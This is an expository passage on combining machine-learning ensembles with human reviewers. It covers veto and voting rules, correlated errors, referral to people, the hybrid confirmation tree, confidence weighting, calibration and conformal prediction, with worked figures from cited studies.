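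The rule can give the veto to one named model, perhaps one that specialises in drug interactions, but the protection is then only as good as that model. It can also let any model block a decision, or require a minimum number of objections. ADAMS's *Class Veto*, an add-on for the machine-learning library Weka, supports both. The user picks a label and a minimum number or share of models. If that many models predict the label, the ensemble outputs it, and otherwise the majority decides. By default, one model is enough and the label is the first on the list. If the first label is "safe", any model can force an approval, which is the opposite of what most people would want from a veto.

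Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested a minimum-number veto using 14 language models to judge AI-written feedback for programming students. Individually, most of the models recognised over 96 per cent of the valid feedback but less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. When four "invalid" votes were enough to reject a piece of feedback, the ensemble caught 30.9 per cent of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. The researchers chose four because it worked best on feedback that people had already labelled, so it may work less well on new feedback.

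About 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid. In 1,000 items, this veto would block 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones, so nearly two-thirds of the items it blocked would be valid. It would be worth using only if passing invalid feedback did at least 1.8 times as much harm as withholding valid feedback. Jain and colleagues mainly wanted the votes to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the veto cut the largest error in those estimates from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points.

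Almost a tenth of the judgements were unusable at first, so some votes were missing. A missing vote is in effect an objection if an item needs ten approvals out of 14, but it counts as consent if blocking the item takes a set number of objections. When the researchers recovered most of the missing votes, the veto's results barely changed, while the largest error under majority voting fell from 14.8 points to 4.8.

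A person can also hold the veto and review what the ensemble proposes. This reviewer may have information the models lack that exposes an error all the models share. But if the screen shows only the mean of 0.72, the reviewer cannot see that one model gave the dose 0.35. The institution must also decide whether the reviewer can release a case that a model has blocked. If not, the reviewer can only add blocks, even if one model blocks far too many cases.

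### A fault detector in which one vote is enough

*Fault Prognosis in Particle Accelerator Power Electronics Using Ensemble Learning* (Radaideh, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combines a majority vote with a veto. It is meant to give early warning of faults in the power units of the Spallation Neutron Source, an accelerator at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The system reads 12 electrical signals, with five models for each. The majority of the five decides whether a signal looks faulty, and one faulty signal is enough to raise the alarm.

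This helps because some faults appear in only one signal, and in a plain majority vote the other 11 would outvote it. But false alarms add up. If each signal gave a false alarm on 1 per cent of pulses, independently of the others, the whole system would give one on 11 per cent. Taking a majority within each signal helps to keep each signal's false-alarm rate low.

The researchers compared this ensemble with eight other methods, and all nine classified 2,000 test pulses without a mistake. They then ran 21 trials in which they gradually changed the machine's settings to imitate a developing fault. The ensemble passed 20 trials, while the next best method passed 11. In the trial that the ensemble failed, the change showed in only one signal, and the other eight methods missed it too. In another trial, the alarm came 56 seconds before the simulated fault began. The researchers traced it to noise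 in the signals, possibly left over from the previous trial. They took the early alarm as evidence that the system works, though an operator might have called it a false alarm.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the one-vote rule, because the ensemble, unlits rivals, also had separate models for each signal. Each trial included only about three minutes of normal running, too little to estimate how often the alarm would sound needlessly over a month. The trials also took place at a test facility, not on the accelerator, and the system counted hard votes. Hardly anyone seems to have published a test of a soft-vote ensemble with a human veto in daily use.

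### What several vetoes cost

Suppose each veto holder wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good cases and misses 30 per cent of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If any one of three holders can block a case, together they miss 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of bad cases. But they also block 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 per cent, of good cases, because a good case has to get past all three. The table also shows the rates when a block takes more than one objection.

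| Objections needed to block | Good cases blocked | Bad cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 of 3 | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 16.3% |

When two of five veto holders must object to block a case, the group misses only slightly more bad cases than three holders who can each block alone, and it blocks less than a sixth as many good ones.

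Economists have studied the same choice in organisations. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compare firms that have to accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project moves up level by level and needs approval at each, so every level has a veto. In a polyarchy, approval from any one member is enough. A committee of n members that requires k approvals can match either extreme or fall anywhere between them. If each member approves a project with probability p, the committee accepts it with probability

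h = Σ (n choose j) p<sup>j</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−j</sup>, summed from j = k to j = n

Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is best for a committee if its members are as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one and the average project would break even. The committee should require more approvals than a majority if members are more likely to pass a bad project than to reject a good one and the average project would lose money.

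The veto holders in the table are much more likely to pass a bad case than to block a good one, which favours a strict rule. But if only 50 cases in 1,000 are bad, their rarity favours a lenient one. The best choice then depends on how much harm a missed bad case does compared with a blocked good one. With five holders, requiring two objections is better than requiring three if a missed bad case does more than 3.1 times as much harm. Letting any one holder block is best only if it does more than about 136 times as much.

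Sah and Stiglitz also find that as a committee grows, the best number of approvals to require rises, but by less than the number of new members. The number of objections needed for a block should therefore rise too. An "any model can block" rule instead keeps that number at one, so it becomes stricter with every model that engineers add.

A hierarchy also leaves a person fewer cases to read than a committee does. Later levels receive only what earlier ones approved, so a person who reviews after the ensemble doesn't have to vote on everything. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a compromise in which a second person decides only when the first person and a machine disagree.

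All the figures in the table assume independent errors. For two veto holders, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that drops this assumption. If the two miss shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of bad cases, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share missed by both = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√[p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)]

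If two veto holders each miss 30 per cent of bad cases, both will miss the same case 9 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, 15 per cent if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, and 30 per cent if they always err together. With three holders, the joint miss rate also depends on how the overlap arises. If all three react identically in 30 per cent of cases and independently in the rest, they miss 10.9 per cent of bad cases, about four times the 2.7 per cent they would miss if they always reacted independently. They also block 11.5 per cent of good cases, only about a fifth fewer than if they always reacted independently.

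Real correlations can be about this large. When Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, the correlation between errors in their written answers averaged 0.25. The researchers also used two kinds of probe to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With the first, pairing models from different families rather than the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With the second, that share rose slightly. Choosing a second model from another developer therefore gives little protection unless that model is also accurate.

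### How many votes a veto is worth

Game theorists use power indices to measure how much each voter affects a result. For a yes-or-no decision, a voter's Banzhaf index is the share of possible combinations of the others' votes in which that voter's vote decides the result. The Shapley index is the chance that a voter tips the result to "yes" if voters join the "yes" side one at a time in random order.

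Suppose approval takes two votes out of three, and one particular voter must be among them. That voter is decisive in three of the four combinations of the other two votes, and each of the others is decisive in one of four. On the Shapley index, the veto holder has two-thirds of the power, four times as much as either of the others. If a person can veto the majority decision of five models, the person has half the power and each model has a tenth. The person's power is limited because approval also requires votes from three of the models.

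These calculations treat every combination or order as equally likely, although real models agree most of the time. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) uses models' actual votes on test cases and presents a fast way to calculate exactly how much each model contributes to correct answers. The method covers only hard, unweighted votes, so it can't measure the value of a veto in an ensemble that averages scores. An institution can roughly estimate the veto's effect by running past cases with and without it and counting how many results change and how many of those changes are improvements.

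### Referring a case to a person

An ensemble can send a doubtful case to a person (referral) instead of blocking it. The usual triggers are a wide spread between the models' scores and an average close to the threshold. The dose with scores of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.35 meets both conditions. Scores of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.70 would meet only the threshold condition, and 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40 only the spread condition. *Multi-hypothesis classifier* (2019) describes a strict version for hard votes, in which the ensemble gives no answer unless all its members agree.

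If 50 of 1,000 cases were bad, the three independent veto holders from the table would disagree on about 167 cases, which would be referred to reviewers. About 19 per cent of these referrals would be bad, compared with 5 per cent of all cases, which should make the bad ones easier for reviewers to catch. Only one or two bad cases would pass unanimously. If the holders reacted identically in 30 per cent of cases, as above, referrals would fall to 117. A manager who looked only at the workload might take this for an improvement, but about five bad cases would pass unanimously.

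How many cases to refer depends partly on how many the staff can handle. A fixed threshold applies the same standard every day, but the workload varies. If an office can review only 100 cases a day and the threshold sends 167, the reviewers must rush or leave a backlog. The office could instead refer the 100 most doubtful cases each day, but then a case that would get a review on a quiet day may not get one on a busy day.

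Closeness to the threshold and disagreement among the models show where the machine is weak, but not whether the reviewer will do better. Learning-to-defer methods try to estimate both. In a simple version, one model predicts how likely the machine is to be wrong about a case, another predicts how likely the reviewer is to be wrong, and the system refers the case if the difference is large enough to justify a review. Suppose a review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 10 percentage points. If the machine has a 45 per cent chance of being wrong and the reviewer 20 per cent, the case goes to the reviewer. If the reviewer's chance of being wrong is 50 per cent, the case stays with the machine despite its high chance of error.

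More ambitious versions train the classifier and the referral rule together, so that training can focus on the cases the classifier will keep. All versions need records of what reviewers decided and what the right answer was. The selective labels problem makes these records scarce in bail cases. The records also go out of date when reviewers leave, gain experience or become busier.

Triggers based on the models' scores fail when all the models are confidently wrong. If a dangerous dose gets scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98, the average is far above the threshold, the spread is tiny and no veto applies, so no one sees the case. Gorbett and colleagues calculate what share of the more accurate model's errors a second model exposes by disagreeing. If the two models wrongly accept 5 and 10 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, disagreement exposes 90 per cent of the more accurate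 model's errors. If the weaker model makes all the same errors plus others, disagreement exposes none of them.

They also propose asking both models about a statement and its opposite, a partial check that works without knowing the right answers. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. After the researchers corrected for the models' habit of answering "yes", the check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers.

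Reviewing a random sample of the cases that nobody referred is a more general safeguard, because it doesn't depend on the models. But the sample has to be large if errors are rare. If one in 200 of those cases is wrong, a sample of 200 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, and reviewers would have to check about 600 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

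## Having the person vote before seeing the machine's answer

A person can also be one of the voters in an ensemble, as long as they answer before they see what the machine proposes. The hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues set out in February 2026, does this for yes-or-no decisions:

1. A person and a machine judge the case separately.
2. If their answers agree, that answer is the decision.
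3. If their answers differ, a second person judges the case and settles it.

If every person is right with probability p<sub>H</sub>, the machine is right with probability p<sub>AI</sub>, and all their errors are independent, then

accuracy = p<sub>H</sub>p<sub>AI</sub> + p<sub>H</sub>(1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)p<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p<sub>H</sub>)p<sub>AI</sub>p<sub>H</sub>

The first term covers cases that the first person and the machine both get right. The other two terms cover cases where they disagree and the tiebreaker sides with whichever is right.

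Suppose people are right 80 per cent of the time and the machine 85 per cent. In 1,000 cases, the first person and the machine agree on the right answer 680 times and on the wrong one 30 times. They disagree in the other 290 cases, where a second person breaks the tie and is right 232 times. The tree is therefore right in 91 per cent of cases and needs a second person in 29 per cent.

The tree departs from the machine's answer only when both people reject it. Here that happens to 64 per cent of the machine's errors and 4 per cent of its right answers, a ratio of 16 to 1. One person deciding alone would have a ratio of only 4 to 1. By the break-even rule, one such person can improve on a machine that is up to 80 per cent accurate, while the tree can improve on one that is up to 94 per cent accurate. In general, the tree beats the machine if

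[p<sub>H</sub>/(1 − p<sub>H</sub>)]² > p<sub>AI</sub>/(1 − p<sub>AI</sub>)

The price is that no single person can overrule the machine any more.

### Tiebreakers compared with advised reviewers

In April 2026 Berger and colleagues used the ten datasets described earlier to compare the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the machine's advice and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten, with a pooled gain of 4.45 percentage points (interval 3.73 to 5.27). More than half of the cases came from one study of rearrest predictions, where the gain was 5.8 points. A simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points, and in four datasets the interval includes zero.

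The gain comes from how the two arrangements handle disagreement.

| When person and machine disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised people ended up right | Tiebreakers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Machine wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

On average, in every 100 cases, advised people changed about 14 of the machine's right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10 of its errors, so they lowered its accuracy. Tiebreakers introduced about six errors and corrected about six, which left the tree roughly as accurate as the machine alone. The tree did better on average than advised people because it overruled the machine less often. In some datasets, though, both arrangements were more accurate than the machine alone.

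The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the machine was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the machine was wrong (the lower row of the table). At those rates, the tree is more accurate overall if the machine is right more than about 53 per cent of the time. However, it protects less well against the machine's errors, which matters for an institution that employs reviewers to stop rare disasters.

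Asking people to answer first does not seem to be enough. In three of the datasets, on deepfake videos, rearrest and skin cancer, the advised people also answered before they saw the advice and could then revise their answer. The tree still beat them by 4.6 to 5.8 points. Having someone who has not yet taken a side settle the disagreement seems to matter more.

The choice of tiebreaker therefore matters. In the five datasets where the same people judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. The table shows how many points the tree gained or lost compared with giving advice to the first person.

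| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middling | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and save its senior doctors for disagreements. The differences are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the same unaided answers were used both to rank people and to calculate the tree's accuracy, so some "strong" tiebreakers were just lucky.

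The tree also needs people who are clearly better than chance. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time and the machine 87 per cent. At those accuracies, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of only about 70 per cent, because when the first person disagrees with the machine, a tiebreaker who is nearly guessing rejects about half of the machine's right answers. The tree still did better than people who saw only the machine's verdict, but people who also saw how accurate the machine was did 6 points better than the tree.

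Explaining the machine's advice did not generally make people as accurate as the tree. Berger and colleagues compared the tree with 16 conditions that gave people explanations or other extra information, and counted the tree as more accurate in 11. That count slightly overstates the tree's advantage, because participants in three of those 11 conditions saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the machine's answer, so they had no advice to accept or reject.

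### When people and machines make the same mistakes

The tree makes the judges independent only in the sense that they do not see each other's answers. It does not guarantee that their errors are statistically unrelated. Tiebreakers were right 71 per cent of the time when the machine was right and 47 per cent when it was wrong. These rates would be equal if the errors were unrelated. The difference presumably arises because cases the machine gets wrong are often hard for people too.

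The February paper models this by supposing that the machine and the tiebreaker each copy the first person's answer in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest. It measures the overlap with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two judges agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. If kappa is 0.3 between the first person and the machine and 0.4 between the two people, and individual accuracies stay the same, the tree's accuracy falls from 91.2 to 85.2 per cent, barely above the machine's 85. The first person and the machine now share an error in 7 per cent of cases instead of 3, and all of those errors stand because the tiebreaker never sees them. The share of cases that need a tiebreaker also drops, from 29 to 20 per cent, so the procedure takes less human work even though it is less accurate.

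A majority vote of three people is also less accurate when their errors overlap. If each person is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 89.6 per cent of cases. If the third person votes only when the first two disagree, the vote takes an average of 2.32 human judgements per case, against 1.29 for the tree. With a kappa of 0.4 between the people, the majority's accuracy falls to 83.5 per cent.

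Berger and colleagues tested the tree against this kind of majority on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events. The tree was more accurate in all six, by between 2.3 and 10.4 points, and used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. It even beat majorities of 15 people. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with each other more than they agreed with the machine, which helps explain why a machine can be a better second voter than another person. However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset. An institution that now pays for several human opinions therefore has good reason to consider the tree, but these results give it no accuracy-based reason to add people if it can let the machine decide alone.

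The tree lets an institution choose which errors to avoid, because engineers can move the machine's threshold. If the machine always output "no", a final "yes" would require both people to vote "yes", as in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy. If it always output "yes", a "yes" from either person would be enough, as in their polyarchy. Thresholds in between give intermediate rates of false positives and false negatives.

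The overlap between newer models' errors and people's depends on the task. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI system was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different developers. Groups of three unaided people correctly answered 36.7 per cent of the items that one model got wrong. When people chose from answers the model had suggested, that figure fell to 20.6 per cent, although their overall accuracy barely changed. This supports collecting human answers before showing the machine's, but the researchers caution that their comparison does not establish cause. They also picked tasks that were difficult for models, which left people more errors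 to correct than they might find elsewhere.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that the correlation between people's errors and GPT-5-family models' errors was only 0.22 when both predicted the results of social science experiments, but 0.96 on a general forecasting test. Some of the higher correlation is unavoidable with yes-or-no events, since two forecasters who each give a 50 per cent chance to something that then happens are wrong by the same amount, even if they reasoned differently.

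Byun and Wilder also work out what a person must know about a machine to be sure of benefiting from its numerical forecasts. Let δ be the lowest plausible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth, γ the highest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and n the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. In their basic model, a combination is guaranteed to beat the person alone only if

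γ < δn

If a fifth of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, the shared error must be less than a fifth of δ. A better forecaster has a smaller n and so can tolerate less shared error. Someone who knew exactly how the machine's forecasts related to the truth could use any new information in them, but few people know this when a model is new or the outcomes take years to arrive. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation between its errors and people's to 0.50 on the forecasting test and to −0.34 for the social science experiments. The other instructions tested changed the correlation little and sometimes raised it.

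### What the simulations leave out

Neither of the two papers on the tree used it in a hospital or court. Berger and colleagues produced the results by pairing judgements that people had already made in other studies, so those people did not know they were breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker might guess that the case is difficult, or learn that a colleague's answer differs from the machine's and side with the colleague. The first person might also take less care, knowing that someone else will step in if the machine's answer is different. A field trial would have to measure these effects.

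The tree also uses more human labour than the advised person it is compared with. It needed a tiebreaker in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised person always worked alone. Averaged over the ten datasets, the tree required about 34 extra human judgements per 100 cases and produced about 3.4 more correct decisions, or one for every ten extra judgements. That could be worthwhile for decisions about tumours but not for decisions about book reviews. A fairer test would give the advised arrangement a second person too.

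### Giving some votes more weight

The tree does not take anyone's confidence into account. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) describes a way of combining human and machine answers that does. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs gave a probability for every category. A statistical model then used photographs with known answers to estimate how reliable each source's confidence was and which mistakes that source tended to make.

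On the most distorted photographs, this method classified 74.8 per cent correctly, compared with 63.6 per cent for a version that used neither confidence nor typical mistakes. The correlation between a person and a machine was about 0.4, against about 0.7 between two people or two machines. A person paired with a machine could therefore beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, but only in the fairly narrow range where people and machines were about equally accurate.

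Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced that model with a simple regression. Each answer counts for or against an option in proportion to the voter's confidence, and past cases determine how much weight each voter gets. The researchers tested it on neuroscientists and three language models, all of whom had to tell the real summary of a study from one with altered results. They chose models that were only slightly more accurate than the people, and adding a person improved every team of models. Without the confidence ratings, adding a person no longer reliably helped. The researchers warn that a vastly superior machine may gain nothing from a human partner.

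Weighting can also handle questions with many possible answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on over 2,000 written cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. Each physician or model listed up to five diagnoses. The top one earned a full point, the next half a point, the next a third and so on, and each score was multiplied by a weight based on accuracy in other cases. Groups that included both physicians and models did better than groups of only one kind. When a model did not list the right diagnosis, an individual physician did 30 to 38 per cent of the time.

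This approach suits open questions because wrong diagnoses tend to differ from one another, with thousands to choose from, while right ones match. In a yes-or-no decision, two voters who are both wrong always agree. The gain may be smaller today because the models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. It may also be smaller in a clinic, because editors chose the cases partly for teaching value and probably left out many routine ones.

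All three methods need past cases with known answers to set their weights, while the tree needs none. Even with such data, it can be hard to tell whose answer to trust. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the model was right on 65.3 per cent of items, and unaided groups of people were right on another 12.7 per cent that it got wrong. Someone who always knew which answer to pick would therefore have scored 78 per cent. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, people, models and confidence measures, and for each one kept the selection rule that worked best in hindsight. The result was still, on average, 0.3 points below the more accurate source alone, because confidence was too weak a guide to which answers were right. The model's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, and the level of agreement among the people was higher for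 a right answer only about 64 per cent of the time.

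## How a machine's uncertainty is calculated and displayed

Reviewers cannot check every recommendation with equal care, so many systems show how uncertain each recommendation is. But a figure such as "70 per cent" can mean several things, and a reviewer who mistakes one meaning for another may check the wrong cases.

### Four figures that are easy to confuse

Doctors can use a calculator called CRASH to estimate the chance that someone with a head injury will be dead or severely disabled six months later. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of a 54-year-old whose estimated risk is 59 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 47.7 to 69.3. The interval describes the uncertainty about that probability, because a different sample of patients would have produced a somewhat different model.

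A forecast can also give the range of a quantity. Suppose a hospital predicts that a patient will stay between 4 and 11 days, using a method whose ranges contain the true length of stay 90 per cent of the time. The bed manager can plan for both ends of that range. A yes-or-no outcome has no comparable range, because the only possible ranges are "yes", "no" and "either". When the forecast is 59 per cent, only "either" would be right at least 90 per cent of the time. The figures 47.7 and 69.3 do not limit what can happen to the patient.

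A model's overall accuracy is measured over many cases and may reveal little about the one on the screen. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* concerns Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the arteries of the heart. In one of the two cities it covers, 2.4 per cent of the children developed serious aneurysms. A program that predicted "no serious aneurysm" for every child there would be 97.6 per cent accurate without distinguishing between them.

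An interval around a probability matters most when it contains the point at which the decision would change. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a wide interval, from 30 to 95 per cent, that may be harmless if the whole range counts as high risk. Riley and colleagues describe a man who wants a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk is at least 5 per cent. The standard formula puts his risk at 5.1 per cent. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the formula and averaged the plausible risks, they got 4.7 per cent, which is below his threshold for a biopsy. If he has to decide today, only that average matters. The width of the interval helps him judge whether to look for more evidence first.

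### Whether scores match what happens

Most classification models give each possible answer a score between 0 and 1. People tend to read the score as a probability, which is safe only if it is calibrated. The last step in a neural network rescales the outputs to add up to one, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that this does not make them match real frequencies.

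Engineers can correct the scores by testing the model on new cases with known outcomes and replacing each score with the rate observed at that score. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) applied such a correction to a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. The average gap between stated and observed rates (the expected calibration error) fell from 6.4 to 0.6 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 81 per cent.

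To check calibration, an analyst groups cases by predicted risk and counts how often the outcome occurred in each group. The table shows these counts for a model that predicts whether hospital patients with bronchiectasis, a lung disease, will cough up blood. The figures come from *Hemoptysis risk in hospitalized patients with bronchiectasis* and cover patients whose records were not used to build the model.

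| Patients by predicted risk | Average prediction | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 21.4% | 2.9% |
| Middle third | 35.7% | 34.3% |
| Highest third | 51.0% | 65.7% |

The model put the three groups in the right order, but its predictions were far too high for the lowest third and too low for the highest. These errors nearly cancelled out, giving an average prediction of 36 per cent against an overall bleeding rate of 34 per cent, so a hospital that compared only these two figures would not notice the problem. If doctors closely watched everyone above 20 per cent, they would spend much of their time on a group in which about one patient in 35 bled.

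A well-calibrated model can become miscalibrated when it is used on a new population. In the Kawasaki study, the rate of aneurysms was 2.4 per cent in one city and 9.7 per cent in the other. If nothing else differed, a model from the first city would understate every child's odds of an aneurysm in the second by a factor of about 4.4, and a child with a predicted risk of 10 per cent would have an actual risk of 33 per cent. The researchers corrected for the mismatch by shifting all the predictions together, which changes their level but not their ranking.

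A model's calibration may change between hospitals for reasons unrelated to patients' health. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that was almost perfectly calibrated at its home hospital. At a second hospital, the actual odds of a prolonged stay were roughly five times what it predicted, possibly because discharge policies differed. Measures of how well a model ranks patients by risk do not reveal such failures. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model still ranked patients well in a new population, but only 61 cases of treatment-resistant disease occurred for every 100 it predicted.

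A county that uses the bail tool described earlier can count the outcomes for people with each score. According to UNC School of Government's *What risk assessment validation tells us about pretrial failures*, the success rate before trial in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, fell from 90.9 per cent among defendants with a score of 1 to 46.4 per cent among those with a 6. Kentucky uses the same tool and had higher success rates, so a judge cannot assume that a score means the same percentage everywhere. Multnomah County, in Oregon, warns that the tool does not give the actual probability for a single person. Two people with the same score may differ in ways the nine factors do not cover, and another equally accurate model might score them differently.

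### Ensemble spread and stated confidence

An ensemble can show how much a probability depends on the particular records used to fit the model. In bootstrapping, analysts draw many new samples from the original records, fit a model to each and look at the spread of the estimates for one patient. Riley and colleagues did this for the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. A model based on 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24 per cent, with an interval from about 8 to 58 per cent. With 40,830 patients, the estimates were far more stable.

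An estimate can be wrong even when the spread is narrow, because the resampled models all share any peculiarities of the original records. In a test of a breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues describe, patients with an estimated 20 per cent risk of recurrence probably had an actual risk of between 25 and 45 per cent.

Language models can state their confidence when asked. Engineers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to each word or word fragment, but companies often withhold these from outsiders. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them now old. The models' average stated confidence was 88 per cent, and their average accuracy was 79 per cent. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, they guessed how long a person would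 live, given the person's sex and age. When the guess had to be within a year of the truth, their average confidence was 34.2 per cent, but the real chance of being right was 9.6 per cent. Models designed to reason before answering were better calibrated, with an average gap on this task of 3.7 points, compared with 15 for the others.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models by the average squared difference between their stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and lower is better. Five of the models did worse than that. The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two had the same score to three decimal places. The better evidence that accuracy is not enough comes from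 models that did worse than the guesser despite reasonable accuracy.

A more recent model was also badly overconfident on very hard questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. Its estimates for the 87 valid problems averaged 61.7 per cent, but it solved only 10.3 per cent of them. This selection method probably widened the gap, since the model was more likely to choose a problem if it underestimated the difficulty. It did better on the problems it was most confident about, solving 4 of the 17 to which it gave at least 75 per cent, compared with 5 of the other 70. Such estimates could help a reviewer decide what to check first, but they don't justify leaving any answer unchecked.

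### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a simple version. For example, a clinic whose model sorts photographs of skin complaints into four diagnoses might want sets that contain the right one 90 per cent of the time.

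1. The clinic collects 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not learn from.
2. For each case, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Say this score is 0.75.
4. For each new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.

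If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 0.55 for eczema, 0.30 for psoriasis, 0.10 for ringworm and 0.05 for melanoma, the set contains eczema and psoriasis. If it gives 0.90 for eczema, the set contains only eczema. A larger set therefore indicates more uncertainty.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the error score for the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties, it therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce large or uninformative sets.

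The 90 per cent is an average over patients and over possible choices of the 99 calibration cases. For any one choice, the long-run rate typically differs from 90 by about three percentage points. The rate can also vary between groups. If 80 per cent of cases are easy and their sets contain the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time, the rate for hard cases could be 70 per cent and the average would still be 90. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple version tends to fall short on hard groups.

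One remedy is to add diagnoses in order of probability until their combined probability passes a calibrated threshold. With a threshold of 0.90, the set in the example would also include ringworm. A clinic can also calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases. But no method can ensure 90 per cent coverage for every patient without making assumptions about the data, and the guarantee no longer holds if the population changes.

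The same procedure works for quantities. A hospital can train a model to predict a range for length of stay, estimating that 5 per cent of patients will stay for less time and 5 per cent for longer. The error score is how far the actual stay fell outside the range. If the score at the chosen position is one day, the hospital widens every range by a day at each end, so a forecast of 4 to 11 days becomes 3 to 12 days.

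### What each display leaves out

| Display | Example | What the viewer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a percentage | "High risk, 59%" | Where the threshold lies and how stable the 59 is |
| Interval bar | A line from 4 to 11 days | Which values are likeliest and how far outside the line the truth could fall |
| Frequency dots | 59 of 100 dots shaded | How the system chose the comparison group |
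| List of candidates | "Eczema, psoriasis" | Which candidate is likelier and what the list omits |
| Verbal hedge | "Medium confidence" | How often such advice is right |

A percentage beside a verdict is ambiguous unless the screen shows what it measures. "Low risk, 80 per cent" could mean an 80 per cent chance that nothing happens, or that the model is right 80 per cent of the time across all cases.

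The designer of an interval bar also has to choose its coverage. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, cite research in which people made more cautious choices when shown a 95 per cent interval than when shown a 50 per cent one. They also note that a summary, such as a central line with a band around it, can make a forecast look more certain than it is. Drawing many separate forecasts shows the spread, but viewers have to work out which outcome is most likely.

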